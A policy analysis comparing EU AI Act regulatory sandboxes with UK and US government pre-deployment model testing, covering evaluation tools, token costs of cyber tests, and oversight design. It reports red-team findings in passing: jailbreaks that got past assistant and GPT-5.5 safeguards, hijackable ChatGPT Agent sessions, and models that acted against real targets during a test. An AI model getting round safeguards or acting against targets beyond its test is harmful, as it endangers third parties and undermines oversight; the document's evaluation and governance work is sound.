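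Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, broke an EU sandbox trial down into 29 activities and asked who could carry them out. They distinguish a "core" sandbox, which offers legal and procedural guidance, from an "extended" one, which also tests the product. A regulator can run the core version alone but must hire technical experts or pay outside ones to run the extended version. The AI Act does not make this distinction, so the participant's needs largely determine how much testing takes place.

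### The tools sandboxes have

*From Blueprint to Reality* (Genicot, 2024) reviewed AI sandboxes that data protection authorities had set up before the AI Act and found that none provided technical infrastructure. Companies came for legal advice and did any testing on their own computers.

Researchers in Luxembourg have since built software for authorities that want to do more. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a free, open-source tool that puts the results of many tests into one format. A user fills in a form about the product, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile that the user can correct. The user then picks tests from a catalogue and decides which results each person may see. A lawyer and an engineer can view the same evidence in different displays. The software can also produce a report for the authority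 to attach to its exit report.

The catalogue holds ten fully integrated tests. Five test language models for bias, performance in several languages, resistance to jailbreaks, answers that draw on retrieved documents, and the safety of agents. The other five are for older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that sort cases into categories or detect unusual events. None measures whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon.

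The Configurator has been piloted only once so far, and only in part. An Italian start-up had built an assistant that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires before some risky uses of personal data. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, where several of the Configurator's developers work, acted as outside tester. It ran a public jailbreak test called StrongReject and found that some attacks got past the assistant's safeguards. After the start-up added protections, the assistant did better on a second run. The results went into an appendix to the official exit report.

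This let the start-up fix a weakness before launch and gave the officials evidence they did not have to take on trust. But the testers ran both of the pilot's tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, so the pilot did not show whether the software can run a trial from start to finish.

Buscemi and colleagues also point out a conflict of interest. The tester usually chooses the tests with the provider, which could leave out difficult ones to make its product look good. The software records the selection so that the authority can see what nobody tested, and the authority can require a minimum set of tests. However, officials need to know which tests are missing to use that power well.

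Other EU programmes mainly serve the companies. Testing and experimentation facilities let firms try AI products in realistic settings, such as a farm robot in a field. They cover manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. AI Factories, which the EU has built around its public supercomputers, offer computing power for training and large-scale testing. A sandbox authority can refer a participant to any of these services and use the results, but they were not created to give officials their own evaluators.

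The UK's FCA offers something similar in its Supercharged Sandbox, which it announced with the chip maker Nvidia in June 2025. The sandbox gives financial firms computing power, data and technical help to experiment with AI. A bank can use it to try out a fraud detector that it could not easily build on its own machines, but this computing power does not let the FCA examine the frontier model that the bank may be using.

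### Why a cyber test uses so much computing power

An AI agent works through a long task in many steps. At each step it uses tokens to read the record of its earlier steps, decide what to do next and issue a command. Testers therefore have to limit how many tokens it can use, and a low limit can make a capable model look weak.

*More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK AI Security Institute, reports how models' results changed as the institute raised their token limit in stages, instead of scoring each model at one fixed limit. Success on its suite of narrow cyber tasks rose steadily. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. The institute and the security company Irregular had reached a similar conclusion in March in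 *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

The limit on tokens per task also affects UK AISI's estimates of how long a cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A decision-maker who saw only the first figure might conclude that a model could help with hacking that takes an afternoon but not with work that takes several days.

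Longer tasks need more tokens even when a model works efficiently. The briefing compared 78 of UK AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, using the cheapest successful attempt at each one. If $T$ is the time a human needs and $C$ is the number of tokens the model needs, the relationship was approximately

$$C \propto T^{b}, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Results varied a lot around this trend, and the institute has so far tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

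A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for security. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human about 20 hours, until UK AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A low limit also makes AI improvement look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the improvement trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

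More computing power improves results only on some tests. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. In cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models solved more attack challenges as spending rose but did not meaningfully improve on a test of defensive investigation. Testers of offensive skills therefore have particular reason to keep paying for longer attempts.

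### What one test might cost

The bill for the tokens in a test is a simple product:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tasks} \times \text{attempts per task} \times \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}$$

The illustrative example below uses the 78 cyber tasks and the two token limits from the briefing. It assumes five attempts at each task and a price of $5 per million tokens. It does not describe what UK AISI pays.

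| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 78 | 78 |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Total tokens | 975 million | 19.5 billion |
| Cost at $5 per million tokens | $4,875 | $97,500 |

Both totals are maximums, since a model that solves a task early stops using tokens. The single price is also a simplification, because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and developers usually charge less for text their servers have already processed and stored. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts this "cached" input at one-tenth of the rate for new input, and output at twice the rate for new input. At those rates, if new input cost $5 and the tokens were 90% cached input, 8% new input and 2% output, the larger bill would fall to about $20,500.

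A single test would be affordable even at $97,500, which is about 6% of what Spain's sandbox pilot expected to spend in an average year. But a testing institute has to repeat the test. Running the large version on three saved copies of each of ten models in a year would cost about $2.9 million in tokens. That is 29% of CAISI's annual budget, about 4% of UK AISI's and roughly twice the expected annual cost of the Spanish pilot. It would cover only one set of tests for one kind of risk.

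Costs could also rise as models become able to do longer tasks. If each attempt used a billion tokens, which is plausible for a task that would take a person a week, running the same 78 tasks five times each would cost $1.95 million for one model. Falling prices would offset some of this, but they would also make long attacks cheaper for criminals, giving testers reason to raise their token limits again.

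Researchers already have to choose between more tasks and longer attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) set a target of 100 million tokens per task and ran five sessions on each, but its computing budget limited it to 14 tasks. To reduce waste, UK AISI has released optstop, a free tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. It is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. Until those methods are reliable, the institute warns, "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

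Besides paying for tokens, a testing body has to build simulated networks, recruit volunteers for uplift studies and pay for laboratory work. UK AISI also had to rebuild some of its security after models acted against real targets during a test. An authority starting from nothing would have to pay for much of this before it could test its first model.

### Borrowing or buying the capacity

A sandbox authority can borrow some of what it needs, most easily software. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and released more of its engineering tools in June 2026. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. With a competent engineer and a customer account, AESIA could probably use Inspect to run a published test on a released model.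 The result would be useful but limited, because the most sensitive tests are not public and a customer account gives access to the model only with the developer's safeguards in place.

Testing bodies can also buy computing power, and developers sometimes provide it for free. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. Credits on that scale would cover every token bill in the example above many times over. But a testing body that relied on them would depend on the companies it was testing for computing power as well as access.

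Specialist staff are much harder to borrow. UK AISI has attracted specialists even though it pays less than the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to take on a wider role but warn that it must avoid overstretching them. Lending its staff to sandboxes would take them away from work on frontier models. If 27 national authorities each tried to hire their own specialists, they would compete with one another, the AI Office and the developers for the same few people.

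The AI Act allows member states to pool their money in a joint sandbox. As of June 2025, Ahern had found no sign that any country was planning one, and she notes that joint fintech sandboxes offer few successful examples to follow. Pooling would make particular sense for model tests, because a model's ability to break into a network does not depend on which country tests it. If all 27 authorities separately paid for the large test in the example, they would spend $2.6 million in total on much the same result.

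An authority could instead hire a private testing firm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that the UK's AI assurance industry, which checks AI products and models for customers, supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Only part of it has experience with frontier models, but a regulator would not need a large team.

The authority would, however, need to know what to ask for. Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed every task that would take a human more than four hours. An official who had read UK AISI's briefing would ask how many tokens the model could use, and might reject the result if the limit were only 2.5 million. Without asking, the official could falsely reassure ministers. The authority therefore needs at least a few staff who could run such tests themselves, even if contractors run them all.

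Genicot also warns that linking a regulator to a testing facility can create a conflict of interest or blur their roles. An authority that has helped a company test and improve its product may find it awkward to penalise the company later. Genicot suggests a single point of entry with separate channels for legal compliance and technical support.

For the products that usually enter sandboxes, hiring an outside tester can work well, as the pilot with the Italian start-up showed. The outside institute needed only a public jailbreak test and one custom test. The case for specialist staff is stronger in the sandbox that the UK government is considering for AI agents that defend computer networks, since officials could hardly judge such a product without people who understand how attackers work. In a sandbox for credit-scoring and recruitment tools, the same specialists would have little to do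 and would probably soon leave for a testing institute or a developer.

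## What happens to the results

In the EU, a sandbox authority can stop a trial because of what it finds, and its exit report can help a company show later that its product is lawful. In the US and UK, a testing institute can only report its findings to the developer and the rest of government.

### From the sandbox to the market

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate mitigation" of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during a trial. If officials find, for example, that the start-up's hiring tool marks down applicants with a disability, the start-up must try to correct this. If nothing works, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the start-up's participation, and must inform the AI Office.

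After a suspension, the start-up could still leave the sandbox, finish the work alone and sell the tool once it passes a conformity assessment, although the authority would keep its ordinary powers to order corrections.

A conformity assessment is how a provider shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself. For some products, such as many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the provider's work. Market surveillance authorities can inspect products already on sale.

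Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take exit reports "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessments "to a reasonable extent". The Act defines neither phrase. For a medical device, a good exit report might spare the notified body some checks. The hiring tool doesn't need a notified body's assessment, so its maker would benefit mainly if a market surveillance authority later questioned the product. The maker could then offer the report as evidence, but the authority would not have to presume that the tool complied.

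Exit reports must cover a trial's results, good or bad, but it is hard to see how an official could take a report of failure "positively into account". Article 57 permits but does not require providers to use the reports as evidence of compliance, so a company with a poor report could leave it out of its file. The European Commission and the AI Board can read an exit report only if the company agrees, and the public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree. Outsiders may therefore learn of an unfavourable finding only in summary, if at all.

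Authorities pass broader lessons to the EU through annual reports. Each authority must send one to the AI Office and the Board a year after its sandbox opens and then every year, with a final report when the sandbox closes. The reports cover incidents, good practice and recommendations, including possible changes to the Act itself. The authority must publish the reports, or abstracts of them, online. The Commission must take them into account "where appropriate", but it doesn't have to change anything in response.

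These reports will come too late to influence how the high-risk rules first apply. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, its first annual report will follow in August 2028, eight months after the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Guidance can come out faster, as Spain's guidelines did in December 2025.

### What developers have changed after government tests

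A testing institute's finding changes a model only if the developer decides to act on it. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which developers explain how they manage AI risks, OpenAI says it uses outside tests, including those by the US and UK institutes, as "an additional layer of validation for key risks" when it reviews a model. It reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it also decides how much of them to include.

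In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic described changes they had made after government tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, when people were already using it.

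UK AISI's work with OpenAI began earlier in the development process. In May 2025 the institute started testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its usage policies, and some to train its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

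Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models' release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one finding led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness. This was a bigger change than OpenAI's one-day repair because it was meant to stop a whole class of attacks, including ones the testers had not tried.

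The institutes support these accounts in general terms. NIST attributes "concrete security improvements" at both companies to CAISI's research and evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the same collaboration and directs readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies probably did not make up the changes, but they and the institutes have an interest in presenting the work as a success.

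Testers cannot always check whether a developer's fix works. In a test of GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

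In all these cases the developer changed its safeguards or the security of a product. Neither company's account includes a release delayed because of a government finding. Fixing a security flaw is usually cheap and protects the company's own customers, so the developer and the institute both want it fixed. They are more likely to disagree if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release with any available safeguards, because a delay could cost the company months of revenue. Anthropic itself chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

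### When another part of government intervenes

Other parts of government can stop a model even though the testing institute cannot. In mid-2026 the US government, citing immediate national security concerns, issued an emergency export-control directive that closed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for every user to ensure compliance, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory.

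The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This allowed Anthropic to reactivate the models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

The export directive was much less targeted than suspending a sandbox trial. A sandbox authority can ask for a specific correction and pause one company's test until the company makes it. The directive restricted people by nationality, whatever they were using the models for, and in practice it cut off Americans too.

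It is unclear whether a CAISI test played any part in the directive. But the Commerce Department runs export controls and houses CAISI, so a developer might reasonably worry that a finding from a voluntary test could lead to a compulsory order. That worry could make developers less willing to share models, but also quicker to fix what CAISI finds.

### Who sees CAISI's findings

The US institute used to publish some of its results. After testing OpenAI's o1 with its UK counterpart in 2024, it published an overview of the findings in each area and a longer technical report, both available through NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes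 the news to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

Some of CAISI's work has come out since then, including a July comparison of China's Kimi K3 and American models, done jointly with UK AISI. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped.

On 8 November the Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

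According to an earlier Reuters report citing The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI about six months before the October report. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. Cairncross's office also made the September request that the US government test new models before UK AISI did.

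Critics told the Associated Press they feared the executive branch might politicise decisions on issues like cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared that officials could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

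Others argued that working closely with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both would help a center with a small budget and no permanent director. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had also asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

The argument about prominence is plausible. If CAISI found that a new model could break into a common type of industrial controller, the National Cyber Director could warn power companies faster than a small unit inside NIST could. CAISI was also never fully independent of the administration, since it already worked under the commerce secretary's directives. But the new arrangement is harder to trust unless CAISI's technical results are published. Without them, outsiders cannot check what the White House says about a model or tell whether someone has softened a finding.

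The Associated Press contrasted this secrecy with car safety, where the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Someone choosing a frontier model has to rely more on the developer's own system card. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because those results depend on the company's internal testing frameworks.

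There are good reasons to keep some results private, since details of a weakness could help attackers and a company that expects bad publicity may share less with its testers. UK AISI also keeps much of its work confidential. Until it published its Trends Report in December 2025, it had primarily shared its results "within government channels and with AI companies", according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even then, it didn't name the two models it had found to differ 40-fold in the effort needed to jailbreak them, so a customer could learn that safeguards were improving but not which product had the better ones.

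UK AISI has since published evaluations of named models, including Mythos Preview. An institute can therefore report how capable a model is without giving attackers instructions, and CAISI could do the same if the administration allowed it.

The rules for US testing are also hard to obtain. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the August 2026 voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to release key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

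### Evidence that sandboxes work

Sandboxes have a longer record than government model tests, but much of the evidence concerns investment. Ahern cites Cornelli and colleagues (2024) and Goo and Heo (2020) for the link between opening a sandbox and a rise in fintech venture investment. She suggests that investors welcome the possible reduction in regulatory risk, but also notes "a dearth of empirical research" on what sandboxes achieve.

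Such a correlation could have other causes, since governments may open sandboxes when their fintech industries are already growing. Comparing individual firms raises a different problem, because regulators choose which firms get in. Most applications to the FCA's sandbox in its first year never led to tests, and investors might have backed many of the chosen firms anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing firms that entered early with similar firms that entered later, since the regulator chose both groups.

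Measuring investment in participating firms may also miss a sandbox's effects on everyone else. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) used comprehensive data from the UK sandbox and found evidence of benefits to people or firms outside it. For example, a successful trial might show other start-ups how a regulator interprets a rule.

Such benefits matter because sandboxes are expensive for the number of firms they admit. Ahern, drawing on the World Bank's 2020 study, points out that sandboxes directly help only a few selected firms. Innovation hubs, where regulators answer companies' questions without supervising a trial, may help far more small firms, and sooner. The World Bank's evidence on competition was mixed.

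None of these findings show that sandboxes make products safer. Investors may fund a lending app because they expect it to be profitable, even if it treats some borrowers unfairly. A study of safety would have to compare complaints, compensation payments or enforcement cases at firms in sandboxes with those at similar firms outside them.

The investment findings may not carry over to the EU's AI sandboxes either. An EU sandbox could have a similar effect to the FCA's if fintech investors valued the regulator's guidance, but it may do little to attract them if they were responding to the FCA's power to waive rules, which EU authorities lack.

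### Evidence that government model tests work

The public evidence for pre-deployment testing consists largely of accounts like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They show that government testers found real weaknesses, but not what would have happened without those testers. The companies might have learned of some of the weaknesses anyway, since OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other tests and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws.

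Counting serious incidents would be a more direct way to measure the effect, but there are too few frontier models. Suppose 2% of untested models cause a serious incident and government testing halves that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about this many models in each group:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

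Detecting a difference between outcome rates of 2% and 1% would take about 2,300 tested models and as many untested ones, at 5% significance and 80% power. The UK AI Security Institute tested just over 30 systems in its first two years. The comparison would also be biased unless models were selected for government testing at random, because developers that withhold a model may differ in other ways from those that share one.

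Researchers could instead measure how hard a model's safeguards are to break. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break the safeguards of two different models. This is encouraging, but the institute warns that progress varies widely by developer, by type of request and by whether a model's weights are open. The comparison also does not show how much of the difference came from government testing and how much from the developers' own work.

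UK AISI's repeated rounds of testing with OpenAI come closer to a before-and-after comparison. But OpenAI knew which attacks had succeeded, so it could have blocked those without making its safeguards much stronger against new ones. A fairer study would give new testers two versions of the same safeguards, one with the fixes prompted by the government's findings and one without, and measure how long each took to break. The developer would have to build the version without those fixes specially, because its earlier safeguards would also lack the improvements it made on its own during the same weeks.

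## Running both mechanisms in one body

Among existing bodies, the European Commission's AI Office comes closest to combining the two mechanisms. It already enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and since 27 July 2026 it has been able to open a regulatory sandbox for some products built on them. The amendment to the Act that allowed this also let the office inspect companies' premises, accept binding commitments from them and impose fines, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes.

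The AI Office can usually order access to a model only once the model is on the EU market, whereas UK AISI is a testing institute that tries to examine models before release. But if the AI Office opened a sandbox, it would have to help companies bring products to market and also judge whether the models inside those products were dangerous.

### A sandbox without a date

Article 57(3a), which the European Union added to the Act in the July amendment, allows but does not require the AI Office to set up a sandbox. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendment, the European Commission expected the sandbox to be operational in 2028, which appears to be the only date it has given. The preamble to the November 2026 sandbox rules, which appears in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), still describes the sandbox as something the office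 "may" establish.

The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would need 53 full-time posts. It planned to give the sandbox three of them, filled by contract staff moved from other work in the office. Three people could give legal guidance to a few companies at a time but could not also test frontier models, so any serious technical work would fall to colleagues who evaluate models for enforcement.

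### Which products could enter

The AI Office's sandbox would take only AI systems covered by Article 75(1), which lists the systems that the office supervises instead of national authorities. Most are made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The list also includes AI in online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whoever made the model.

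The article makes exceptions where another authority has special expertise or responsibility. For a frontier developer, the results would look like this:

| Product | Could it enter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool that the developer builds on its own model | Yes | One company makes both |
| A hiring tool that its subsidiary builds on the same model | Yes | One corporate group makes both |
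| A start-up's hiring tool that rents the model | No, but a national sandbox could take it | Different companies make the model and the tool |
| A chatbot inside a very large social network | Yes | The platform rule applies, whoever made the model |
| The developer's own AI medical device | No | EU product safety law covers medical devices |
| A safety control for a power grid | No | National authorities supervise AI in critical infrastructure |
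| A tool that helps judges interpret the law | No | The article leaves the administration of justice to national authorities |
| A new model with no product around it | No | It is not an AI system |

The last row excludes an unreleased model on its own, which is what a testing institute most wants to examine, because Article 75 of the EU AI Act refers only to AI systems. However, a developer could add a chat window and standing instructions to the model and apply with the resulting system. The authority would have to decide whether that system was innovative enough. Under the November preamble, novelty can come from new technology at any stage of a system's life cycle, so a new model inside an otherwise ordinary chatbot might qualify.

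Small firms would have priority, as would "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses under the EU's definition. Few of them are likely to qualify, because most companies that build both a general-purpose model and a product are large. The exceptions could include suppliers whose tools run inside a large platform and European start-ups with their own models. If enough of them applied, a frontier developer would have to wait for one of the few places that three staff could offer.

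### Whether the protection from fines would cover the model

Participants in an AI Act sandbox cannot be fined under the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. In a national sandbox, this protection matters only for products, because national authorities have no power to fine a company over its general-purpose model. But the Commission can fine a frontier developer for both its product and, under Article 101, its model.

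Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties on models, withholding information or refusing access. The maximum for a large company is 3% of its worldwide turnover. A waiver that covered only the product would still leave a company with a turnover of €20 billion facing a possible fine of up to €600 million over the model.

The wording of Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act gives the developer a reasonable argument that the waiver covers both. It rules out fines "for infringements of this Regulation", which also contains the duties on models. The paragraph deals with other laws separately and sets an extra condition for them, which suggests that the first waiver applies to the whole Act. The Act also treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so a developer could argue that the authority that guided it in the sandbox is the same one that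 now wants to fine it.

The argument for a narrower reading is that the waiver depends on following a sandbox plan, and that plan deals with an AI system. If OpenAI tested a tutoring product and followed every instruction, but had never properly assessed the systemic risks of the underlying model, its good conduct in the trial would have nothing to do with that failure.

The history of the text also favours the narrower reading. Legislators wrote the waiver in 2024, before the AI Office could run a sandbox, and left it unchanged when they added Article 57(3a). The July amendment gave the office power to fine companies over the systems it supervises, using the penalties in Article 99, but did not connect those penalties with Article 101. The waiver also mentions only "prospective providers". OpenAI would be a prospective provider of the tutoring product, but it would already be a provider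 of the model if the model were on sale.

The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, though no court can rule on it until the sandbox exists. It would be hardest to apply where the office's guidance concerned both the product and the model. For example, the sandbox team might advise OpenAI on what the tutoring product needs from its model documentation. If OpenAI followed the advice and the Commission later found the documentation inadequate, the Commission would find it difficult to defend a fine. EU law protects legitimate expectations that an authority has created through precise assurances, so OpenAI could contest the fine on that ground even if Article 57(12) did not help it.

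The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating in each sandbox plan which duties on models the trial covers. Article 101 allows fines but does not require them, so the Commission could probably also promise not to impose them for matters in the plan. The FCA made a similar promise in its letters to firms in the first fintech sandbox.

### What a merger would gain

The main practical argument for a merger is the shortage of people who can test advanced AI. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission said member states were struggling to find specialists, and supervising products and models together would create a "unique concentration of specialized knowledge". It also argued that evaluating a company's products and models together would give a fuller picture of the risks. Companies would deal with one regulator instead of several national ones.

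The argument is most convincing for AI agents, because what an agent can do depends on both its model and its tools. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An evaluator who tested only the underlying model, without the product's access to a browser and the user's accounts, might have missed them, and an official who checked only the product's legal documents probably would have too.

A merged body could also get deeper access than a national sandbox. A frontier developer that enters with its own product can show the authority the weights and switch off the filters, which a start-up that rents a model cannot do. If a trial found bias in the developer's hiring tool, the AI Office could ask the developer to check the training data, change the model and repeat the test.

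The office's evaluators could also get earlier access to models, because sandboxes are meant for products not yet on the market. If a developer planned to launch a new model and a new product together, the evaluators could examine the model before release as part of a sandbox trial of the product. They would still need the developer's agreement, but the sandbox plan would put it in writing, with a timetable and a list of tests.

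The remaining attraction of a merged body is that it could offer developers more in return for thorough testing. UK AISI can give a developer useful findings, but it cannot tell the developer how a regulator will interpret the law or protect it from a fine. The AI Office could do both. How much a frontier developer would value this depends partly on whether the waiver of fines in Article 57(12) covers the model or only the product. If it covers only the product, the officials testing the model could still fine the developer over what they found. Guidance on the model rules might be worth more to the developer than the waiver, particularly while those rules are new and nobody knows how strictly the Commission will apply them.

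### What a merger would put at risk

Genicot warns that a regulator may find it awkward to punish a company it has helped. This applies to any sandbox authority, but the AI Office would have more roles to reconcile than most. It would advise the developer and write the exit report. Then, as the market surveillance authority for the same product, it would have to give favourable weight to its own report.

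If the office made a mistake, few other bodies could correct it. The Act makes the office solely responsible for supervising these products, so a national authority that suspected a breach could only ask it to act, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it would. Some high-risk products, chiefly certain biometric systems, need an outside conformity assessment. The office is responsible for that too, but it must hand the work to notified bodies, so those products get at least one independent check.

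Developers might also become less open. UK AISI's work with OpenAI depended on the company sharing unfinished safeguards. A company would have reason to be more careful if the testers could report a weakness to colleagues who impose fines. Its lawyers might want to attend every meeting and approve every document, and its engineers might stop volunteering information about problems. The July amendment gives companies some grounds for caution. When the AI Office makes a simple request for information about a product it supervises, the company does not have to answer, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer.

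This conflict could already arise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A month earlier, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the Act's enforcement. If the sandbox had been open, either company could have been answering the Commission's questions about one product while sharing early test results on another with the AI Office.

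A company that builds on someone else's model could worry that evidence it gives the European Commission will reach the model's developer. Under the Commission's July rules on fining model developers, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case accepts that the accused developer, or its outside lawyers, may be able to see them. A social network that had found a serious fault in a supplier's model during a sandbox trial might hesitate to hand over its evidence because it would still need the supplier.

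It is uncertain how much less open developers would be with a merged body, because no frontier developer has yet worked in a sandbox run by an authority that could fine it over its model. The American experience gives only indirect evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic was working with the US government on access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a few months after the same government's export directive had led the company to shut down two models. The threat of a compulsory order did not end cooperation, although Anthropic may have felt it had little choice.

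The AI Act's sandboxes are meant to foster innovation and competitiveness and to speed products to market. Those aims suit a trial of a hiring tool, but they are a poor guide when the same office has to decide whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

The Commission's plans show how the two aims could become mixed. It proposed to measure the sandbox's progress by the number of companies asking to enter, which would reward the office for being popular with the companies it supervises. It also wanted to fund most of the new enforcement staff from the Digital Europe programme, arguing that their work would help accelerate AI development and deployment in Europe. An official under pressure to attract participants would have a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness, though none of this proves that the evaluators would be lenient.

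Separate testing institutes have a similar problem. UK AISI belongs to a government department that promotes science and technology, and CAISI has "innovation" in its name. But neither has to persuade start-ups to join a programme, and neither writes reports that help a company get its product to market.

Secrecy is another obstacle. A sandbox is supposed to teach other companies and regulators, and the November preamble calls for "wide dissemination of the outcomes". But someone testing a model's ability to attack computer networks often needs to keep the test questions, the successful attacks and sometimes the result within a small group. The AI Office could leave such tests out of the public reports, but the data protection officials and other regulators in a trial would still have to be kept from seeing them.

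A merged body in the EU would also have less classified information to draw on, because member states remain responsible for national security and the AI Office has no intelligence agency like the NSA. The body could run demanding tests for cyber and biological risks, but it would depend on national governments for much of its information about real attackers. Those governments might be reluctant to share it with an office that also runs a sandbox for start-ups.

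### Keeping the roles apart inside one office

The office could address many of these objections by separating its teams, but each barrier removes some of the benefit of merging. One group could advise sandbox participants, another could test models, and a third could decide whether to open a case. But if the people who test models cannot talk to the sandbox team, the office no longer has a shared pool of skilled staff, and the developer may have to explain the same model twice.

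As a compromise, the same engineers could test products in the sandbox and models for enforcement, since a good cyber test works in much the same way in both. Officials who had never worked on the sandbox trial would decide whether to pursue a fine. This would require more staff than the three the Commission planned, and the engineers would need clear rules about what they could tell their colleagues.

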